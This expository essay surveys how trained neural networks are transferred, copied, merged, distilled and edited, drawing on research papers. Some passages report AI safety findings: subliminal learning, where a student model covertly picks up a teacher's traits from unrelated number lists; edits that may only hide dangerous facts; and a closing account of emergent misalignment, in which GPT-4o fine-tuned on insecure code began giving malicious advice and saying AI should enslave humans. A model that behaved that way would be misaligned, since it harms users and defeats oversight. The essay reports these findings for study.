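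The neural system read the whole sentence and produced the translation piece by piece, without a phrase table. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues had people rate translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The new system closed nearly 90% of the gap to human translators from English to Spanish and 60% from Chinese to English. The raters saw isolated sentences, so they could not catch mistakes that only show up across a paragraph. Google also added a hand-written penalty to the search for the best translation, to discourage translations that left out parts of the sentence.

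General-purpose language models have since overtaken systems built only for translation. The 2024 findings of the yearly translation contest are subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" (MT is machine translation).

### Using the same representation twice

AlexNet's two extra networks had first trained on a larger collection of photographs and then on the contest's own. The second round could build on the first because edges, textures and shapes are useful for any photograph. Hand-designed features can be reused too, as SIFT was for years, but a learned representation can carry over features nobody knew how to design and reduce the number of examples the next task needs.

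The bound on cloning errors given earlier shows roughly why. With a million candidate policies, it took a thousand recorded episodes to limit departures from the demonstrator to 1.7%. If an earlier task has already narrowed the candidates to a thousand, fewer than 600 episodes are enough for the same limit. This works only if the right policy is still among them, so a representation learned on the wrong task may not reduce the number of episodes needed.

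Robotics is a good place to test this because demonstrations are laborious to collect. A person usually has to steer the robot's arms through each one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained a single network on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, combining the team's own recordings of more than 500 tasks with public robot data. The team then fine-tuned copies of the network on new tasks and compared them with networks trained only on the new task. The people running the real robots did not know which network was in control.

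Across five difficult simulated tasks, the fine-tuned networks needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the networks trained from scratch. On a real robot that had to set a breakfast table, a network fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further through the task than one trained from scratch on all of them. The network trained from scratch never completed the task.

Without fine-tuning, the general network did no better overall than the single-task networks, even on tasks it had trained on, and it did worse on real robots in ordinary conditions. Even after fine-tuning, the robot failed to move in 89 of 200 attempts at one simulated task. The team later found a mistake in how it had prepared the training data, which may have reduced the general network's performance.

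The examples used for pretraining can come from people instead of robots. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on recordings of people using their hands raised average task completion by over 55% compared with training from scratch. Adding a small amount of matched human and robot data gave the best results.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The computing power available to researchers hardly changes during a single project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what they know about the subject. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. Sutton singles out search and learning as two such methods.

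The essay's first example is chess. According to Sutton, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed in 1997 when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because they had been trying to program human understanding of the game. Sutton's other examples are Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge always helps at first and is satisfying to work on, but later holds progress back. Sutton recommends building in methods that can discover things and leaving out what people have already discovered.

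AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works as an engineering* (2021), written by a panel of researchers, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply that AI's successes "have all required substantial amounts of human ingenuity". The panel adds that people still choose the right architecture for each job, such as *convolutional* networks for images, which apply the same small detector at every position in the picture. It also expected the rising cost of computation and the lack of data to drive researchers back to specialised components. That forecast has held up poorly, since larger general networks have kept improving. The point about architecture has weakened as well. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues trained transformers, which had little built in about how pictures work, on images. With about a million training images, the transformers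 did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 14 to 300 million they matched or beat them. The convolutional networks' built-in assumption had substituted for data, as Sutton's account would predict.

Of the measured cases, ImageNet supports Sutton's argument most clearly. A network that learned its own features beat the features people had designed over years by eleven percentage points, and one of the main human contributions to that network later turned out to be unnecessary. People still had to photograph, collect and label the images, but they did not have to tell the system what a cat looks like.

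Machine translation has supported the same conclusion twice. First, a single network replaced the hand-designed steps, and then models not designed specifically for translation replaced that network. Google's hand-written penalty for untranslated words slightly supports Brooks's view.

In Stockfish, the credit is split more evenly between learning and human knowledge. Learning beat twelve years of work on hand-written terms, mostly because of computation spent on scoring positions in advance. But the search around the network relies heavily on human judgement about which moves to skip. According to the Stockfish FAQ, deep searches follow about 1.5 moves per turn on average, out of 20 to 40 possible ones. People also still choose the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of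 pawns. These inputs resemble the old hand-written terms, but they also fit Sutton's explanation. The network has to run in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor, which limits its size, and built-in knowledge is useful when computation is fixed. Even the 1997 program combined computation with human knowledge, since its builders had put hand-made chess features into its chips.

The robot experiments support Sutton on the value of scale. In simulation, when the Toyota team had only 15% of the demonstrations for a new task, performance rose with every increase in pretraining data. The experiments also support Brooks on where that data came from, since people performed the demonstrations, chose the tasks, built the simulator and wrote the tests for success. A chess engine can generate billions of positions by playing itself because the rules of chess are a complete simulator that fits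 in a few pages of code, but no such code exists for a kitchen.

### Work that stays in ordinary code

Brooks's position is strongest where an answer has to be exact. The network that learned to add on a clock with 113 positions needed thousands of passes through its training data. One line of code does the same exactly for a clock of any size. Stockfish also uses endgame tables that list the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces and take up about 17 terabytes. These tables add only a little to its strength in ordinary games, but where they apply, the engine uses them to rule out bad moves before it starts searching.

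Language models can also leave exact calculation and record lookup to conventional software. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues tested a model on school arithmetic problems, then on the same problems with much larger numbers. When the model worked through the problems in words, its accuracy fell from about 66% to just over 20%. When it wrote a short Python program and let the computer run it, accuracy fell only from 72% to about 61%. Models have since become much better at arithmetic, but developers still let agents run code, and an agent that needs a customer's balance queries the database.

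Tool use still depends partly on learning. People wrote the Python interpreter and the database software, but the model writes the particular program or query, and it learned how to do that from examples.

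## Copying: a whole model copies exactly, a single skill does not

A weight file can be copied bit for bit, as source code can. A machine that loads the file gets everything the network learned, so a company can train a model once and run it on thousands of computers. Anyone who downloads Stockfish gets its trained network too, without repeating the training.

A programmer can also copy a single function from one program into another, because the function has a name, a first and last line, and a list of inputs. Nothing in a network marks where a skill begins and ends. The weights that detect a road edge may serve other purposes too, and each weight has meaning only in relation to the units it connects.

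### Two versions of one network

A very small network shows the problem. It has two hidden units and computes

> ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. For x = 3 the network computes 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it computes 0 − 3 = −3. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the output. Each cell below gives a unit's incoming weight, then its outgoing weight.

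| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Units swapped | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Swapped network with the original's unit 1 pasted in | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2x if x is positive, otherwise 0 |

Averaging the original network with the swapped one produces a network that does nothing, even though the two do the same thing. Copying a single unit fails too. Someone might copy the original's unit 1 over unit 1 of the swapped network to transfer its skill with positive numbers. But the swapped network already handles positive numbers with unit 2, and the copy would overwrite the unit that handles negative ones.

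This freedom to reorder units is called *permutation symmetry*. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has more than 10^3,498 equivalent orderings. A network ends up with one of these orderings by chance, as with units A and B. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

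### Lining networks up before merging them

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo the shuffling by reordering the units of one network to match those of the other, then averaging the weights. One of their three methods uses only the weights. It multiplies each weight in one network by the corresponding weight in the other, adds the products, and searches for the ordering with the largest total. For the two small networks above, the total is −4 at first and +4 once the units of one are swapped back, after which averaging is harmless. Finding the best ordering for a deep network is computationally intractable, so the method improves the ordering one layer at a time, which usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

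The team measured success by the *loss barrier*, which is how much worse the network gets partway through blending one network into the other. The barrier disappeared for networks that read handwritten digits, but for CIFAR-10 pictures it disappeared only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, reordering cut the barrier by 67%. In another test, two networks learned from differently skewed halves of a picture collection. The merged network had a lower test loss than either, though not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the pictures.

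Merging more than two networks is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that the original method aligns each network with the average of the others, which may be a poor network. It proposes merging the networks in pairs and then merging the results, which takes more computation.

Even a perfect merge combines two whole networks and does not extract a single skill from either. It also relies on the networks having learned similar units, so reordering the units probably could not reconcile a network that adds by the clock method with one that uses the pizza method.

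### Subtracting the starting point

Models that developers fine-tune from the same pretrained model mostly avoid the ordering problem, because their units start out in the same places. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) takes advantage of this. It subtracts each weight of the pretrained model from the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one and calls the list of differences a *task vector*:

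> τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pretrained)
>
> θ(new) = θ(pretrained) + λτ

Here θ stands for all the weights, and λ sets the strength. Setting λ to 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ weakens the skill. Adding the vectors for two tasks gives a model that can do both, sometimes better than models fine-tuned on each task alone.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Fine-tuning on task A shifts them by (+0.3, 0), and fine-tuning on task B shifts them by (0, −0.2). The sum of these shifts, which are called task vectors, is (+0.3, −0.2) and contains both changes intact. If task B had shifted the first weight by −0.3 instead, the changes would cancel and the merged model would have learned neither task. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), real models are often closer to the first case, because adding two task vectors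 to a model produces roughly the sum of the activations that each produces alone.

Vectors from other tasks can replace missing examples. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives a formula based on analogy. If an unseen task relates to task A as task B relates to task C, its vector is approximately τ(A) + τ(B) − τ(C).

Merging this way takes little compute because it doesn't require training on all the tasks together, but the merged model may not match each separately fine-tuned model on its own task, which is the ideal. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) argues that existing ways of combining vectors have not reached the method's full potential. Removing a skill also has side effects. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) measures removal by how far accuracy on the unwanted task falls while the model keeps at least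 95% of its performance on a control task, so the test allows up to a 5% loss on the control task.

A task vector is the closest thing to cutting and pasting a skill between networks, but it contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including unintended changes. It also works only with a model that has the same architecture and, in practice, the same pretrained weights. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact adapter to add to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of *rank* 8 stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The adapter is a small file that copies exactly, but like a task vector, it is useful only with a matching model.

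### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argue that people wrongly equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a network of a different form. They suggest treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A new network, the *student*, can then learn the mapping from examples that the old network, the *teacher*, has answered.

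The teacher's answers are more informative than ordinary labels because they are probabilities. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. To make such differences count, distillation softens the probabilities with a *temperature* T. If the network gives category i a raw score of zᵢ, its probability is

> qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

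With raw scores of 10 for the car, 4 for the truck and 0 for the carrot, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The student trains to minimise −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's softened probability and q is the student's at the same temperature. If a student got the car right but swapped the probabilities of the truck and the carrot, its penalty would be only 0.01 at temperature 1, but 0.09 at temperature 5. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. When the correct labels are known, Hinton and colleagues also add a smaller term that rewards the right answer. They multiply the softened term by T², because its slopes shrink by that factor as the temperature rises.

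On handwritten digits, the team's large teacher network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20. The team then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about threes came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for other digits. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Raising a single number, the student's bias toward answering "3", brought this to 98.6%, though the team chose the new value using the test images.

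Distillation is therefore behavioural cloning with a network as the demonstrator. Like other demonstrations, the teacher's answers show what to do without specifying how to do it.

### The mechanism does not come along

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. Both can continue a list of numbers scattered among other words. GPT-2 has an *attention head*, one of the parallel units in each attention layer, that attends to earlier mentions of similar items, and the student has no counterpart to it. The student also packs several functions into single components, and its performance drops more when one of them fails. Some of these differences are unavoidable with half the layers.

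Size is only one reason for such differences. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without needing a description of it. They alter the parts of each network that do not matter for the task, which produces variants that should still work the same way. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. One task was to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. On this task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two families.

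Researchers can also try to copy a mechanism deliberately. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this with a Llama model of 8 billion weights as the teacher and one of 3 billion as the student. The task was to remember which box holds which object. They paired attention heads across the two models by how much performance dropped when each head was removed. Then they trained the student to give the right answers and its heads to resemble their partners. The numbers inside the two models do not correspond, so they rewarded each student head for matching its partner in which pairs of examples it represented similarly.

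The student's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82, compared with 0.78 for ordinary distillation and 0.85 for the teacher. Pairing the heads at random reduced accuracy to 0.63. On a second task, about what a character in a story believes, the gain over ordinary distillation was only 0.02.

The method requires access to the teacher's weights, a known mechanism for the skill, and a student that already has a weak version of the skill. These conditions are hard to meet because nobody has identified the mechanism for most skills. *OPMD* (2026) instead trains translators between the teacher's and the student's activations, then teaches the student to produce intermediate results that have the right effect on its own later computation. After training, the student runs without the translators or the teacher.

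### Traits that nobody meant to copy

Although copying one chosen skill is difficult, a model can easily pick up a trait that nobody chose to copy. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, such as "You love owls," and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything else. Then they fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

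*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with the Qwen2.5-7B model as both teacher and student. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time after training on about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher. Qwen students trained on a million lists named it in 57–80% of answers. A Llama student trained on the same million lists named it in only a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

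A small example shows why the starting model matters so much. Two tiny networks both give a "cat" score of 2x and a "number" score of 3x. In the first, one hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 feeds both scores. In the second, each score has its own hidden unit, also with an incoming weight of 1. The teacher is a copy of the first network with its incoming weight raised to 1.5. For x = 1, this change raises the cat score from 2 to 3 and also raises the number score from 3 to 4.5.

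Two students then train their incoming weights to match only the number score. The student that started as the first network has to raise its shared weight to 1.5, which also raises its cat score to 3. The student that started as the second network raises only the weight for numbers, so its cat score stays at 2. The students behaved identically before training and trained on the same data.

Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect with digits. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and a student with the same starting weights trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still learned to classify digits. They also argued mathematically that, under suitable conditions, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

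In language models, the trait seems to be mostly a single direction in the activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a consistent direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Models encode concepts differently, so the direction that helps one model predict its own numbers helps another much less.

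Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small Pythia models that differed in starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any student trained on numbers from an unbiased model did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among them |
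| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences can pass between unrelated models too, but usually only weakly. The strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Sharing an origin with the teacher no longer gave an advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers. This is less surprising because those probabilities cover animal names too, and removing the names from a version of this training sharply reduced the transfer.

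Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights and peaked at intermediate adapter ranks. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate (step size) for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly, and full fine-tuning also passed it on when trained on 500,000 lists. So the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. It still has limits, because Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often faded when the standing instruction at the test differed from the one during training.

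The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words and had it answer unrelated questions. Fine-tuning a student from the same base model on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on lists of numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and none with a man's name. The copies were partial, and some skills passed only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities.

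Someone who uses distillation to copy one skill therefore can't keep the teacher's other traits out of the student just by filtering the examples by subject.

### Knowledge that cannot leave its hardware

Every method so far needs a machine that can store weights exactly. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton considers giving up this requirement. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so any chip can run the same weights and the knowledge is what Hinton calls immortal, since it survives when a machine breaks. But making every chip behave identically takes energy. A network could instead learn to use the quirks of one particular piece of analogue hardware, which might let a very large network run on a few watts. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*, because the weights would be useless on any other piece of hardware and the knowledge would be lost when the original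 failed.

Distillation could still pass on the knowledge, though only approximately. The old hardware would answer examples, and the new hardware would learn to give each possible answer the same probability. The probabilities help a great deal because a correct label chosen from 1,000 categories carries at most about ten bits of information, while a full set of probabilities supplies 999 independent numbers.

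A brain is in much the same position. Nobody can load one person's connections into another person's head, so people have to learn from what others say and do. They have to learn from a machine the same way. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess knowledge from the network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

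Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that went beyond human knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all improved at solving positions that called for the same concepts. With only four players, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result also does not show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts as AlphaZero represents them or found the same moves by different reasoning.

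## Editing: changing one behaviour without changing others

Before changing a function, a programmer can search for its name to find the code that calls it. The search can miss hidden dependencies, as it would in a large rule base, but it is a starting point. A learned model's weights have no names to search for, and every input passes through the same weights. A change meant for one input can therefore alter the output for any other, and the weight file doesn't record which outputs will change.

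Most research on this problem studies edits to facts, because a fact is small and has a clear right answer. When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, a sports database needed one new entry, but a language model whose training ended before the move has no such entry to overwrite.

### Finding where a fact sits

The usual approach is *locate-then-edit*: find the part of the network that supplies a fact, then change the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known version. They find the part by *causal tracing*, which takes three runs of the model. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the runs are:

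1. Run the model normally and record all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded activation at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried the information.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activations of a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately; attention contributed much less. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle feed-forward parts work like a lookup table that takes in a subject's name and outputs stored properties,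 which attention later carries to the end of the sentence.

### Rewriting one entry

The last step of a feed-forward part multiplies a list of activations, the *key* k, by a grid of weights W. The product Wk is the layer's output. ROME (rank-one model editing), the method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture, changes W in three steps:

1. It computes k for the subject by running the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations at the name's last token.
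2. It searches for an output m that makes the model complete the sentence with the new answer, say "Paris". The weights stay fixed during this search, and a penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower.
3. It changes W so that the key k now produces m.

The simplest change that achieves the third step is

> W′ = W + (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

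The term m − Wk is the gap between the wanted output and the current one. Multiplying W′ by k gives the current output plus this gap, which is m. Multiplying W′ by another key q gives Wq plus the gap scaled by qᵀk / kᵀk, which measures how much q overlaps with k.

Suppose keys and outputs have only two numbers each, and the first output number stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. Let the rows of W be (1, 0.33) and (0, 0). The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), so its output is (1, 0), Seattle. Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, has the key (0.8, 0.6), and its output is also about (1, 0). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the new output m has to be (0, 1), so the gap between the new and old outputs is (−1, 1). The market's key overlaps the Space Needle's by 0.8, so the edit also moves the market's output by 0.8 of the gap, to about (0.2, 0.8), which is mostly Paris.

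A different update can protect the market. The kᵀ in the formula selects which keys respond to the change, and another direction u can take its place if the formula then divides by uᵀk. The direction (1, −1.33) is at right angles to the market's key, so the market stays put. But somewhere else now moves that the simple update would have left alone:

| Key | Share of the gap added, simple update | Share added, update that protects the market |
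| --- | --- | --- |
| Space Needle (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Pike Place Market (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| A third place (0, 1) | 0 | −1.33 |

ROME uses the direction C⁻¹k, where C summarises the keys that the layer receives on a sample of Wikipedia text. If the sample contained only the two Seattle landmarks, this would give exactly the protective direction above. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts changes to directions at right angles to the keys of the knowledge it should preserve. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit estimates those directions from a finite sample, so its protection is only approximate. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and much more room to avoid collisions than this example, but if networks store features in superposition, some keys will inevitably overlap.

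ROME did well on the tests of its time. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 7,500 false facts, one at a time. After each edit, the model almost always rated the new answer as more likely than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased questions. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it rated the true answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new fact cut that figure to 40.4%. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but the edit did not affect what it wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan.

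The overlap problem also appears in real models. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) took pairs of facts and computed the overlap between the two facts' activations at a single layer. They then edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's predictions for the other shifted. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between overlap and shift was between 0.70 and 0.92. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation, so overlap may predict less well for facts picked at random. Still, an editor can use overlap somewhat like the programmer's list of callers, to rank which facts an edit might disturb, though it doesn't trace dependencies.

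### Successful edits in the wrong place

Locate-then-edit assumes that the best place to change a fact is where it is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by tracing each fact separately and editing it at different layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

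Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success is no evidence that the fact was stored there, which is a problem for the lookup-table picture. They got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success, and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact. They suggest that information builds up across layers, so a strong change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, a programmer can correct a program's output by overwriting a variable just before it is printed, while leaving the wrong stored value unchanged.

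There is some evidence that editing hides old facts without erasing them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, leave the old fact stored in the model and suppress it by distorting attention. Blocking a small set of weights, identified from a few edits, also restored original answers for other edited facts. Someone who edits a model to remove dangerous or private information may therefore only hide it.

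More recent editing methods rely less on tracing to decide where to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked with models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with the ones that tracing found but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them out.

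### What else has to change

If Messi plays for Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. A database query that looks up his team and then the team's league gives the right answer as soon as someone changes the team. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits, to find out whether the same happens in a language model. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Afterwards the model should say that:

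- Nicholas's sibling is Prince.
- Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, has the new sibling too.
- The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has the new sibling.
- Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling, and his mother is still the same person.

Editing methods mostly fail to update the facts that follow from an edit. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that MEMIT made 99.8% of the requested edits in Llama-3-8B, but only 18.6% of the facts that followed logically from them changed accordingly. The figure was 19.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 23.7% for fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter. After editing with MEMIT, the model correctly answered 34.3% of questions that combine the edited fact with another fact. Some questions of this kind, like the one about Paisley Park Records, don't contain the name "Prince", which probably makes them harder because the edit responds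 to the activations at the end of the name.

The benchmark has flaws that can bias results in either direction. Dong and colleagues note that some questions depend on intermediate facts the model never knew, which makes editing look worse than it is. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the test questions about related facts, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying.

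An edited model can also give the new answer where it contradicts the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, when it was French. When asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still tended to answer "English".

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. On three of the datasets, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to the negated question 52–89% of the time, depending on the method. On the fourth, the rate was only 4–8%, although ordinary edits also worked less often there. They nevertheless write that every method collapsed on every dataset. In the reverse test, the researchers edited in the statement that something was *not* the case and then asked the positive question. Even on the fourth dataset,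 the model named the rejected answer 34–56% of the time, and it did so more often on the others.

Some of this may be a weakness of the models rather than the edits, since an unedited model might also finish "is not" with whatever it associates with the name. That explanation fits another result less well. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93% of the time on one dataset but judged the same statement true only 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues compare editing to an *adversarial attack*, a tiny change to an input that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer. The editing procedure rewards the model for saying "English" after the name and gives it no examples of when not to, so the model only needs to link "Darrieux" with "English".

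### Repairs

Dong and colleagues make the missing inferences outside the network. Their program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for patterns, such as that people usually have the nationality of the country where they were born. A language model then judges which patterns hold generally. When someone edits a person's father, a rule implies that the mother should now be the new father's spouse. The program queries the model for the spouse's name, then edits in both the new father and the new mother. With MEMIT, 58.7% of logical consequences changed when this method was used, up from 18.6% without it.

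The share of successful edits fell to 90.0% because the program now had to store several facts under the same subject, and therefore under nearly the same key. A version that merges those edits brought it back to 98.2%. Some edits also have no single right set of consequences. If Alice becomes Carol's sister, either Alice's father or Carol's has to change, and neither the program nor a database can determine which.

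*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first measures both kinds of failure together. Across five existing methods on GPT-J, edits updated 63% of the related facts they should have changed, but also altered 65% of the facts they should have left alone. The paper's method plans the new outputs for an edited fact and its related facts together. It makes smaller changes where a key is close to one that needs protecting, and rejects an edit if the planned outputs would not reliably produce the right answers.

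On Llama-3-8B, this method got 72.1% of logical consequences right, compared with 63.1% for the best rival, and kept 72.4% of the same subject's other facts, compared with 58.7%. It made 96.2% of the requested edits, about three points fewer than the best rival, partly because it refused some. These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because here every method also received the related facts to edit. With those facts, AlphaEdit gets 60.5% of logical consequences right. Even with that help, the best method gets more than a quarter of the consequences wrong and disturbs more than a quarter of the subject's other facts.

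Errors also build up over successive edits, because each update slightly alters what earlier ones were meant to preserve. *BetaEdit* (2026) measures this effect under AlphaEdit's kind of protection and tries to limit it. In its tests, most of the older methods had stopped working altogether after thousands of edits, whereas a database can take millions of updates without degrading this way.

None of these repairs was designed for the negation failure. Adding consequences or protecting neighbours does not teach a model how "not" affects the meaning of an edited fact.

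### Changing behaviour by further training

Developers usually want to change how a model behaves in general, and there is no single key for that, so they fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. They don't try to choose which weights change, and, as with the lane lines and the grass, the examples rarely determine what the model learns.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues describe an extreme case of training that changed unrelated behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none.

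The controls in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) help explain this. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the request framed as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. An answer that adds a security hole to someone's program without telling them fits two descriptions, "write insecure code" and "harm the person asking", and training makes that answer more likely whichever description the model ends up following. When the person has asked for flawed code to learn from, only the first description fits.

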